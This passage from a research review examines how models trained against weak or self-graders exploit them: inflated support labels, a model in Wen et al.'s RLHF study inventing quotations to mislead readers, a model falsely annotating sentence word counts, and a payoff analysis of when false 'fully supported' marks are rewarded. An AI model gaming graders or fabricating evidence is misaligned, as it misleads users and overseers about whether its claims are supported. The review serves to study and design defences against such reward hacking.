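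The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and separately against a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different companies graded the same answers but did not influence the training. Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader that all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Medical, start | Medical, end | Science, start | Science, end |
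|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39% | 65% | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21% throughout | no upward trend | 19–28% throughout | no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the apparent new progress was false. Some of the rise in this false share could occur without extra exploitation, because once real progress slows, a larger share of new credits will be mistakes. But the answers also got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

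Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of these mistakes by type. In 36.0% of them, the grader gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, it treated implicit content as explicit, such as by inferring a claim the answer never made. The remaining 29.4% were imprecise matches, and in most of those the answer was merely on the right topic. The proportions hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both graders, although the weak one made about seven times as many mistakes.

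A support grader might mistakenly pass a sentence because the passage backs half of it, because the claim seems to follow from the passage, or because the two share a subject. Thakur et al. and Verma both found similar mistakes in graders that had the source text.

Verma's error rates give a rough idea of how much exploiting the grader could raise the pass rate. Suppose that 60% of a generator's statements are supported, and that GPT-5 wrongly fails 11.6% of those. If every unsupported statement cites the wrong case, GPT-5 passes 0.4% of the unsupported statements and 53% of all statements. If training makes every unsupported statement cite a wrong page of the right case instead, GPT-5 passes 44.5% of them and 71% of all statements, although still only 60% are supported. Verma's errors did not come from an optimiser, so this example illustrates how much the pass rate could rise but doesn't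 predict what training would find. The 18-point rise is not far below the 22 points in Zhou's main run.

### Experiments that rewarded support

Rentschler and Roberts tested the setup closest to a self-grading RAG generator. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 1,600 reading-comprehension questions, each with a passage. One version was rewarded only when its answer matched the reference. The other was also rewarded when the model itself judged that the passage supported the answer, whether or not the answer seemed factually correct.

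They tested both on FaithEval-Counterfactual, where the passages contradict common knowledge and the correct answer follows the passage. The additional reward raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4%. With 300 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly 1 to 16 points, but the direction is encouraging because the self-judgement seems to have taught the model to rely more on the passage.

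On held-out questions from the training datasets, average accuracy fell from 62.1% to 57.0%. Nearly two-thirds of that fall came from one of the eight datasets, DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic on figures in the passage, so the right answer may not appear there. A grader that checks whether the answer appears in the text could reject it, which might explain the drop. The tests compared the model's answers with reference answers, so they can't show whether its own support judgements became more lenient.

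*EvidenceRL*, whose gains in supported diagnoses came up earlier, used a separate frozen grader. This was a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one text entails or contradicts another. For a piece of evidence $d$ and the generator's written reasoning $r$, the score is

$$
P(\text{entail} \mid d, r) - P(\text{contradict} \mid d, r)
$$

The team calculated this score for each section of the patient's record and each retrieved passage, and kept the one furthest from zero. The final reward gave grounding twice the weight of correctness.

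The team also trained models without the grounding part of the reward, which helps to show where the gains came from.

| Average grounding score | Before training | Reward for correctness and format | Grounding reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.3 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34.3 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.5 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

The first increase, of 4 to 11 points, is unlikely to be grader exploitation because nothing in the reward depended on the grounding score. The second, of 12 to 21 points, came when training directly targeted that score, while diagnostic accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. Some of the second increase could be exploitation. The NLI model checks whether the record entails the reasoning, so a generator might score well by restating the patient's results even if they don't establish the diagnosis.

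To test for this, the team had a second NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-large, grade the five medical models again.

| Change across the five models | Graded by the reward model | Graded by the second model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with support | up 5.3 to 29.8 points | up 1.0 to 16.0 points |
| Wrong diagnoses that the evidence contradicts | down 1.5 to 13.4 points | down 0.3 to 1.8 points |

Scores from both models improved, but the second model's improved much less. The paper attributes the difference to DeBERTa's lack of biomedical training, which is plausible, and concludes that the gains are genuine because both scores rose. That agreement is too weak to support the conclusion, because exploiting the grader can also produce a smaller gain under a second model. Calculated from Zhou's published rates, the pass rate rose by about 22 points under the model's own verdicts, 12 under the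 Gemma judge and 5 under the Llama judge, while accuracy didn't rise at all.

*EvidenceRL* has an advantage over Zhou's case because diagnostic accuracy improved along with the grounding score. The team also audited the correctness reward. According to a language-model judge, 98.0% of the diagnoses it accepted from trained models were correct, as were 97.2% of those from untrained ones, so the models hadn't learned to exploit it during training. The team didn't audit the grounding reward this way, and no clinician or other human assessor checked whether the evidence supported the diagnoses. In the legal experiment, a DeBERTa-v3-large model supplied the grounding reward itself, so the second check isn't independent there.

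## When users and raters reward the appearance of support

Optimisation pressure can also come from people. A user who sees a citation or a "supported" mark may trust the answer more and vote for it. If a developer trains the next model on such votes, that model may cite or mark more freely, even if nobody has opened a source. Unless people compare the answer with the passage, their verdicts measure how well supported it looks and are not an outside check of whether it is supported.

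The evidence concerns three signals. A citation points to a source but doesn't grade it. A support label, such as Self-RAG's "fully supported", grades how well the source supports a claim. Confident or persuasive wording does neither but can still make a claim seem supported. Most studies tested citations, so they provide only indirect evidence about support labels.

### Votes and citations

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where users put a question to two anonymous search-based models and voted for the answer they preferred. Between March and May 2025 they collected 12,652 votes on 13 models. They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the odds that answer A beats answer B:

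$$
\log \frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta\,\Delta
$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the general strengths of the two models, $\Delta$ is the normalised difference between the answers in some feature, and $\beta$ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. For the number of citations, $\beta$ was 0.209. Between two equally strong models, a one-unit lead on this normalised scale would raise a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

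The team then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims by retrieving the pages for about 800 conversations and having a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label each claim-citation pair. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. The irrelevant group included sources on a neighbouring subject and claims that differed slightly from the page, which a voter could hardly notice without opening it.

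These are correlations, and an answer with many citations may also be more thorough. Length had a larger coefficient (0.334) than citations did. Miroyan and colleagues seem to have estimated the two effects separately, so some of the apparent preference for citations could be for longer answers. Labelling mistakes by Gemini would also make the coefficients for supporting and irrelevant citations more similar. Still, there is no sign in the votes that users rewarded support itself.

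In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) measured citation precision and asked people how useful the answers seemed. The two were negatively correlated (−0.96). Bing Chat had the most precise citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, while YouChat had the least precise citations and the highest ratings. Liu and colleagues attribute this to copying, because a sentence copied from a page is almost always supported by that page but may not answer the question. The correlation compares only a few products from 2023, so it is weak evidence about current systems. A similar trade-off appeared in Self-RAG, whose answers became less fluent when Asai and colleagues gave support more weight in the ranking. Training on perceived usefulness alone could therefore make citations less accurate, even if users had no particular liking for citations.

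### Experiments with bad citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether citations cause trust by adding them to some chatbot answers and not to others. They had 303 people ask the chatbot ten questions each and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw zero, one or five citations. In the "valid" condition the links were the top search results for the answer, and in the "random" condition they came from other participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number that showed its web address when the participant moved the mouse over it.

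Valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points over no citations, and one citation worked about as well as five. Random citations scored 0.27 points lower than valid ones, so these users discounted irrelevant citations. According to the paper's abstract, even random citations raised trust, but they scored only 0.13 points higher than no citations. The sample sizes imply a standard error of roughly 0.1, which is too large to establish a difference that small.

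The 0.27-point discount is also less certain than it looks. Participants moved the mouse over a citation in only about a tenth of the answers that had one. When they checked a random citation this way, their average rating was 7.55, about 0.6 points below the level for valid citations. Checks at that rate would explain only about 0.06 points of the discount. The rest may partly reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups, because the analysis treats each participant's ten ratings as independent.

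Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, found no discount in a much larger experiment. They showed 4,927 US adults nine answers from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with search results. The text of each answer was the same for everyone, and only the presentation varied. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a 7-point scale, a small effect (p = 0.03 in a test that reshuffled participants between groups). Participants were also more willing to share answers that had links.

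Li and Aral then replaced one link in some answers with a bad one. Trust fell by 0.02 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.01. Participants who met a bad link in their first answer did not trust the answers less either, even though they spent the most time reading then.

This was a milder test than random citations because only one link per answer was bad. That link was broken in five of the seven altered answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. The irrelevant page is the case closest to an unsupported citation, but the interval for those two answers, −0.14 to 0.12, is wide enough to include a penalty as large as the whole benefit of having links.

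Two of Google's nine answers were already faulty and didn't need to be altered. When asked about government policy to fight inflation, the system recommended more public spending and lower taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The source matched the subject and much of the wording, as *Lying* did for *The Lie*. Yet inflation was one of the three topics on which links significantly raised trust.

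Both teams collected their data in spring 2024, and people may have become more careful since. Together, the experiments suggest that users sometimes notice when a source is plainly unrelated. But the experiments give little reason to expect users to notice when a source is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claim, a mistake that language-model graders also tend to miss.

### Coloured support marks

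Li and Aral also tested something close to an explicit support label. They highlighted some statements in green or orange and told participants what the colours meant. Green meant that Google had found content likely to be similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. One version of each answer had both colours and the other had only orange.

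On average, highlighted answers scored 0.16 points lower on trust than plain ones, and answers with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both orange and green. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, answers with only orange scored about 0.33 points below plain answers, while answers with both colours scored about the same as plain ones. The green highlights therefore seem to have offset the loss of trust from the orange ones, contrary to Li and Aral's conclusion that highlighting reduces trust in either version.

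The experiment had no version with only green highlights, and Li and Aral put green only on statements with valid references. It therefore doesn't show how much a favourable mark raises trust by itself, or when the evidence doesn't justify the mark. It does suggest that an honest unfavourable mark can substantially reduce trust, since orange highlights lowered trust by more than three times as much as reference links raised it. If a developer trained a generator on ratings like these, the strongest effect on its labels might be that it stops writing "no support". It would then have to use a more favourable label or leave the statement unmarked.

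People also spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer than on a plain one. Neither group had links to open, so this doesn't measure checking, but a designer would hope for a warning to make people spend longer on an answer.

### Training on human approval

Unlike these studies, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) trained a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict people's judgements, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

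Wen and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages. For each question, the model chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. They trained the model with two reward models. The first had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a general website for comparing chatbots, and the second from people's judgments of arguments about this kind of question.

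To test the effect of training, researchers hired 35 experienced readers to judge the model's answers, gave them the passage and three minutes per question, and paid them more for correct verdicts. The readers didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Source of the reward | Rise in answers approved | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
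|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |

The model was hardly more accurate than before. The last two columns count only questions that the model got wrong both times, so they compare its arguments for wrong answers on the same questions. Readers used the full three minutes in both cases, so they hadn't become lazier. The problem came from the reward, because when Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy improved and the model misled readers far less often.

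The trained model argued more consistently than the untrained one and was better at making up evidence. For one wrong answer about open-access publishing, it presented invented statistics as quotations, and a reader approved the answer because of them. The untrained model also invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing confident wording, but it doesn't isolate the effect because tone, structure and false quotations all changed together. The answers also had no citation links or support marks. The readers' task was harder than an ordinary support check because the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, more than most people can read in three minutes, whereas a RAG user usually compares one sentence with a much shorter text. The result still matters for support labels because these readers had the evidence in front of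 them and a financial reason to use it.

### When an unearned mark pays

Whether votes reward over-marking depends on how often people check. Suppose a "fully supported" mark on an unsupported answer gains $g$ units of preference when nobody catches it and loses $l$ units when somebody does. If people check a share $r$ of answers, and a check catches the false mark with probability $d$, the average payoff is

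$$
(1 - rd)\,g - rd\,l,
$$

which is positive whenever

$$
r < \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{g}{g + l}.
$$

With a gain of 0.5, a loss of 2 and checks that never miss, over-marking increases expected reward whenever people check fewer than 20% of answers, even though the loss from being caught is four times the gain from going undetected.

Real checks miss some false marks. As a rough guide to how often, the readers in Wen's study rejected 53% of the wrong answers before the model was trained with the Chatbot Arena reward and 30% afterwards.

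| Chance that a check catches the false mark | Over-marking pays below this checking rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
| 53% | 38% |
| 30% | 67% |

So the amount of checking needed to discourage false marks can rise during training, as the answers become more convincing.

The calculation also assumes that the alternative to a false mark is no mark, which neither gains nor loses anything. But a generator that has to label every sentence would write "no support" instead, and the orange highlights suggest that users penalize that label. If that label loses the generator 0.5 units, the threshold with perfect checks doubles from 20% to 40%.

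Known checking rates are well below all of these thresholds. Ding and colleagues recorded a check on 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%. At that rate, with a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 2, a false mark would still produce an average net gain of about 0.26 units even if every check caught it. A check meant moving the mouse over a citation, which revealed only the web address, so people probably read the sources for a smaller share of answers. About 42% of people who saw citations checked at least once, including 58% of those shown five citations and 25% of those shown one.

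Li and Aral don't report how often people opened a source. They counted all clicks on the page, including those used to enter ratings, and adding links raised the total by only about a third of a click per answer. The participants were paid and had no personal stake in the answers. People might check sources more when a medical or financial decision depends on the answer, or less when they are in a hurry. Li and Aral point out that only search companies can run such experiments on their real users, and that these companies are unlikely to publish the results.

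The assumed penalty of 2 may also be too high. In Ding's data, answers with random citations were rated about 0.16 points higher than answers without citations when nobody checked the citations, and 0.18 points lower when somebody did. With those values, the threshold would be near 47%. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero, so they only hint that an answer loses little more trust when a random citation is caught than it gains when the citation goes unchecked. Participants who discovered a random citation also didn't rate the chatbot's later answers lower.

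If a user votes before opening the source, a false mark carries no penalty, because the vote reflects the gain from the mark but not the loss when the user discovers it is false. The penalty would be larger if users concentrated their checks on doubtful answers, because false marks would then face more scrutiny than the average rate implies. Ding and colleagues did find that participants checked more when trust was low. But after allowing for trust, participants with random citations checked less often than those with valid ones, so the extra checks were not concentrated on the answers that most needed them.

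### Observed and inferred links

The loop has three links, and the evidence for each differs by signal.

| Link | Citations | Support marks | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trust or prefer answers that have the signal | observed | partly observed | observed |
| A developer trains a model on people's preferences | inferred | inferred | observed |
| The trained model uses the signal more, without better answers | inferred | inferred | observed |

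Wen and colleagues built the only complete loop, for arguments, and ran it once, on a small model. For citations, the second link needs only a routine step. Miroyan and colleagues published their vote data and suggest that others could use it to train reward models, perhaps combined with objective measures of support. The votes alone would give a reward model no basis for distinguishing supporting citations from irrelevant ones, and it couldn't open the cited pages unless someone built it to.

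For support marks, the third link depends on the earlier analysis of preference pairs, where training on favourably marked winners made the label more lenient. None of these studies trained a generator on votes over answers with visible support marks, so it is unknown whether the effect occurs outside the simplified model, or how large it is.

When Miroyan and colleagues entered a search model in a general chatbot comparison, they turned citations off so that the links wouldn't bias the votes. A developer could hide support labels from voters in the same way. Voters could then no longer reward the labels directly, but, as with a masked label, training could still favour answers that only sound well supported.

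## Rewards that pay for an accurate grade

Masking a support label, or hiding it from voters, keeps it from affecting the reward. A developer who has an outside check can also reward the model directly for labels that agree with the check. A correct "no support" then gets the same reward as a correct "fully supported". Most experiments with such rewards come from mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

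### Paying for faults the generator finds

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a language model to write mathematical proofs and grade them. They started with a verifier, a model that lists the faults in a proof and scores it 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). Mathematical experts scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its scores were to theirs.

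The team then trained a generator to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore changed the reward to

$$
R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\big(1 - |s' - s|\big)\,m
$$

where $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the generator's own grade and $m$ a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the generator's written analysis. With a good analysis ($m = 1$), the payoffs are:

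| Verifier's score | Generator's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Under this reward, a wrong proof receives some credit only if the generator gives it less than full marks. If the generator's own grade were the whole reward, the last row would receive full credit.

The weights matter because a generator could also get the accuracy reward by writing an obviously bad proof and grading it 0. That would guarantee a reward of 0.24, but a genuine attempt with a 10% chance of success, also graded 0, would average about 0.29. If the two weights were swapped, the bad proof would receive 0.76 and the genuine attempt about 0.71, so the accuracy reward has to stay smaller than the reward for the answer.

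Shao and colleagues had noticed that the verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, list faults that weren't there, and still earn full reward. The factor $m$ addresses this weakness. They trained another grader to check whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. With this feedback, the average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, though the same grader measured that quality. A RAG developer could similarly reward a correct support label only if the generator also quotes the words in the passage that justify it.

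### Grades and probabilities

Scoring a grade by its distance from the truth discourages the generator from expressing doubt. Suppose a proof is either right or wrong, has a probability $q$ of being right given what the generator can tell, and can receive any grade $s'$ between 0 and 1. The average accuracy score is then

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[1 - |s' - s|\big] = (1 - q) + (2q - 1)\,s'
$$

This is a straight line in $s'$, so the best grade is 1 whenever $q$ is above one half and 0 whenever it is below. At $q = 0.7$, a grade of 1 scores 0.70 on average, while a grade of 0.7 scores only 0.58. Since the best grade is 1 for both a 51% chance and a 99% chance, a reader can't tell them apart from the grade.

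With the squared distance, the average becomes

$$
\mathbb{E}\big[1 - (s' - s)^2\big] = 1 - q(1 - q) - (s' - q)^2
$$

which is highest when $s' = q$. In the same example, a grade of 0.7 now scores 0.79 and a grade of 1 still scores 0.70. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule, and this one is the Brier score. The logarithmic loss of ordinary next-token training is another. Self-RAG's original training therefore already rewarded calibrated probabilities, although they were probabilities of the critic's verdicts.

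Squared error can cause trouble if the generator must choose one of three labels. Count "fully supported" as 1, "partially supported" as 0.5 and "no support" as 0, and take a statement that is fully supported with probability $q$ and otherwise unsupported. The middle label always scores 0.75, while "fully supported" scores $q$ on average and "no support" scores $1-q$. The middle label is the best choice for every $q$ between 25% and 75%, so "partially supported" comes to mean "not sure". Under absolute error, the middle label never beats both of the others. A developer who wants both a clear label and a calibrated probability could apply the squared error to the probabilities behind the labels, which Self-RAG already uses for ranking.

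### What the verifier misses

All of these rules train the self-grade to predict the verifier's judgment. If the verifier passes a wrong proof, a generator that grades the proof 1 earns the full reward, and one that correctly grades it 0 loses 0.24.

The all-or-nothing tendency can make a verifier's mistakes worse. Suppose the verifier wrongly passes 60% of some recognisable type of unsupported statement, and the generator can identify the type but not which examples the verifier will catch. "Fully supported" then agrees with the verifier more often than "no support" does, so the best policy is to grade every statement of that type "fully supported". The generator's false-support rate on that type becomes 100%, compared with the verifier's 60%. If the verifier passed only 40%, the best policy would be to grade them all "no support", and the generator's false-support rate would be 0%. Squared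 error would give grades of 0.6 and 0.4 in these two cases, which at least reflect the uncertainty.

The accuracy reward also does nothing to stop grader exploitation, since 76% of the total reward still depends on the score the verifier gives the proof. Shao and colleagues tried to keep the verifier ahead by retraining it on new proofs. In the last two rounds, an automated process replaced human labelling. The verifier analysed each proof many times, further model calls checked the faults it reported, and a proof received the top score if these checks confirmed no faults. Repeated analysis can catch faults that the verifier sometimes misses, but a proof whose only fault is one it always misses enters the training data labelled as correct. The team reports that the automated labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks, but gives no error rate.

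Human experts graded only some of the published results:

| Test | Result | Who graded the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 83.3% of points | experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 73.8% of points | experts |
| Putnam competition 2024 | 118 of 120 points | experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | ahead of DeepMind's system on the basic half | experts |
| 91 in-house problems | ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | the team's own verifier |
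| 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist | self-chosen proofs beat the average | the team's own verifier |

The three competition results are strong, but they come from a large search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, so they don't show how far to trust a single self-grade. The shortlist test is more relevant. For each problem, the generator picked the best of 32 proofs by its own grades, and its picks scored well above the average. The verifier did the scoring, so this mainly shows that the generator had learned to predict the verifier's scores. Shao and colleagues say that on the competition problems the generator didn't fully solve, it "typically identifies the genuine issues", but they don't say how often.

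### A bonus for matching the outcome

*Closing the Reflection Gap* (Zhu, 2026) tested a simpler reward on models that write database queries. The model writes a query, sees what the database returns and marks its answer correct or wrong. Ordinary reinforcement learning bases the reward only on the query, so when the query is bad, it also discourages an accurate "wrong" mark, just as DPO discourages an accurate "no support" grade in a rejected answer.

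Zhu's method, RefGRPO, adds a small bonus when the mark is right:

$$
\tilde r = r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[\text{mark} = r]
$$

Here $r$ is 1 for a correct query and 0 for a wrong one. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.1 for the first two-thirds of training and 0 afterwards, because keeping a bonus to the end cost some accuracy on the task. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B when it could make several attempts:

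| | Before training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RefGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68.7% | 75.1% | 76.5% |
| Answers marked "wrong" that were correct | 54.3% | 44.4% | 7.7% |
| Answers marked "correct" that were wrong | 25.0% | 22.8% | 22.4% |
| Wrong answers marked "correct" (calculated) | about 73% | about 84% | about 94% |

The paper emphasises the large improvement in the second row. The last row, the counterpart of the false-support rate, got worse. Zhu doesn't report this figure, but it follows from the published averages for task accuracy, marking accuracy and a score that combines the two. The model stopped flagging its correct answers as doubtful largely because it hardly flagged any answers at all.

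Some of this may come from the setting, since a model that can retry tends to stop once its answer looks right. With only one attempt, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with RefGRPO caught roughly three in ten errors, about as many as with ordinary training, and almost eliminated false alarms.

The bonus also allows this behaviour. If three-quarters of the answers are correct and the model can't tell which, marking every answer correct earns the bonus three-quarters of the time. RefGRPO's marks agreed with the outcome 77.8% of the time, only 1.3 points more often than if it had marked every answer correct. A RAG generator whose statements are mostly supported could likewise earn most of an accuracy bonus by writing "fully supported" every time.

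Unequal payoffs can prevent this. Let $G_s$ be the difference in reward between the right and wrong label on a supported statement, and $G_u$ the same difference on an unsupported one. The favourable label is the better choice only if

$$
q > \frac{G_u}{G_s + G_u}
$$

*Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge whether actions in a graphical interface worked. The model gains 2.5 for a correct "yes" and 2.0 for a correct "no", and loses 2.0 for a wrong "yes" and 2.5 for a wrong "no". It therefore maximises its expected reward by answering "yes" when the probability that the action worked is above 4/9, or about 44%. The threshold is below 50% because a needless "no" interrupts the task. A developer who wants "fully supported" only above 80% could make the difference in reward between a right and a wrong label four times as large for unsupported statements as for supported ones.

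### Scoring an answer without writing a label

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, dealt with the imbalance by weighting correct and wrong answers so that each group counts equally. Their model doesn't write a grade at all. After the last word of a mathematics solution, the method reads the probability $\pi(z)$ that the model gives to a token it otherwise never uses there, and converts it into a score:

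$$
r_s = 0.1\,\big(\log \pi(z) + 23\big)
$$

Training adds to the loss the squared difference between this score and the result of a program that checks the final answer against the known one. The score is 0 when the probability is $e^{-23}$ and 1 when it is $e^{-13}$, or about two in a million, so training can move the score across its whole range while barely affecting the text. When Yang and colleagues instead tried an ordinary next-token loss, which pushes the probability towards 1, the model's mathematics got noticeably worse. A Self-RAG generator may not have this problem, because it already writes a label at this point.

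The LaSeR paper measured grading with an F1 score that combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy on wrong ones, so a model that approves everything scores 0. Three base models scored 51.0, 49.2 and 38.8 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 72.5, 79.6 and 77.6 after LaSeR. Their accuracy on the mathematics rose by 0.5 to 2 points. These results are better evidence than RefGRPO's that a model can learn to recognise its own errors.

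The equal weighting means the score is no longer strictly a probability. For example, if 80% of solutions are correct, the best score for a solution with an 80% chance of being right is 0.5. Even so, the average calibration error on the mathematics tests (the gap between the score and the share of correct answers) was only 0.09.

The results outside mathematics were much weaker. On two sets of general questions, a correct answer scored higher than a wrong answer to the same question only 61% and 58% of the time, where chance is 50%. The checker there was a 1.5-billion-parameter model instead of a program, and Yang and colleagues suggest that its mistakes partly explain the weaker results. A support checker would also be a model in most RAG systems, so these results may be a better guide to RAG than the mathematics results.

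They also tried using the trained score as the only reward for the solutions, while the program kept correcting the score. Training collapsed after another 60 steps. Even a constantly corrected grade may be unsafe as the only reward for answers.

### Pairs that differ only in the label

Preference training can also reward accuracy. Besides using an outside check to choose between answers, a developer could pair one answer with two different labels and prefer the label that the check confirms. Both outputs contain the same answer, so its probability cancels, much as the probability of the identical statements did in SelfCite.

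In the earlier model of leniency $b$ and discrimination $k$, the labels contribute

$$
M = b + k \ \text{ for supported text}, \qquad M = k - b \ \text{ for unsupported text.}
$$

Every pair raises $k$. Supported text raises $b$ and unsupported text lowers it, so the two effects cancel at the start of training if there are equal numbers of each. The developer could then train the answers separately with the labels masked. This calculation has the same limits as the earlier one.

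### Confessions

In DeepSeekMath-V2 and RefGRPO, one total reward covers both the answer and the grade, so an accurate grade of a bad answer also slightly reinforces that answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a design that rewards the two separately. After answering, the model is instructed to write a report, which OpenAI calls a confession. The report lists what the answer should have done, whether it did so, and any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

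In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Boaz Barak and three OpenAI colleagues compare this arrangement to an anonymous tip line where a wrongdoer can collect a reward for turning himself in and keep what he gained from the offence. The model likewise loses no reward by reporting a fault.

One published example resembles a false support label. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after the first sentence, which has 11 words, and added similar counts to later sentences. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

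OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unreported must be higher. If the model had broken instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have left 22% of those violations unreported.

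In another experiment, a weak model graded both the answers and the confessions. The model being trained learned to exploit the weak grader in its answers, so their apparent accuracy rose while their true accuracy fell. Its confessions became more accurate, until they reported nearly every violation. According to OpenAI, this is because a truthful account backed by evidence is usually easier to produce than an invented one that gets past the grader.

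A reply on the forum LessWrong, *being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, doubts that this advantage will last. A report that nothing is wrong is as hard to check as the original answer. The same is true when checking whether a passage supports an answer. A grader can quickly confirm that one named claim is missing from the passage, but it has to check every claim to confirm that they are all there.

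OpenAI found that most unreported violations came from confusion, such as when the model hadn't noticed its own mistake. This is a serious limit for support labels, because a generator that mistakes *Lying* for *The Lie* would probably repeat the error in its confession. The experiments were also small, and confessions are meant to reveal bad answers rather than prevent them.

### Making the grader commit first

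An accurate grader matters in all of these designs. Zhou's self-judging models came to pass most of their own wrong arithmetic. When Zhou told a Qwen3-4B judge to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain, it still passed 71.9% of wrong answers. When Zhou required the same judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was grading, it passed only 1.2%. A Llama judge with the same requirement passed 3.5%.

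A judge that works out its answer independently passes a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake. Its false-pass rate therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was 7% for this judge.

Zhou also used a stricter version as the training reward. The judge never saw the generator's answer, and a program compared that answer with the judge's own. Across three runs, this version passed none of about 380 wrong answers. It prevented inflated grades, but the generator's accuracy stayed flat, as it had with the ordinary judge.

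Extra computation may explain part of the difference. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the solving judge in Zhou's Gemma runs had 2,048 and could reason before answering. The method also needs a judge that can do the task. In the experiment on choosing among 16 programs, committing first cut the gap between judged and real pass rates from 0.378 to 0.227 for the 8-billion-parameter judge. For the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637.

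Exact matching won't work for most support judgements, and Zhou leaves open-ended answers to future work. The same order of steps could still be useful:

1. The grader reads the question and the passage, but not the answer. It writes down what the passage says about the question and quotes the relevant words, or notes that the passage doesn't say.
2. A program checks that the quoted words are in the passage.
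3. The grader reads the answer and compares each claim with its note.
4. For any claim that the note doesn't cover, the grader must find and quote further support, or fail the claim.

For the question about *The Lie*, the grader would have to write down the title that appears in the passage before seeing the confident answer "Sam Harris". For Verma's wrong-page citations, it would have to describe a page about casinos before reading the claim about context.

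This proposed procedure is untested. Zhou's limit on false passes doesn't apply here, because the last two steps rely on judgement and the grader has seen the answer by the fourth step. A grader that confuses the two titles could also confuse them in its note. Notes that omit details could make the grader too harsh on long answers. But finding what a passage says is usually easier than solving a problem, so fewer graders should be too weak for the task.

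### Simpler measures and their costs

Masking the label tokens has almost no downside, but Zhu has evidence that it isn't enough when the label is also the reward. In a follow-up experiment, the 3-billion-parameter model trained for two more passes over the data with its own label as the only reward and the label tokens masked. When training started from the ordinarily trained model, the share of answers it labeled correct rose to nearly 100%, though fewer than 70% were correct, and accuracy improved by only 0.5 points. When training started from the RefGRPO model, the share stayed near 83% and accuracy rose by 2.8 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the answers changed to suit the grader or the grading became more lenient, but it does suggest training the label for accuracy before using it as a reward.

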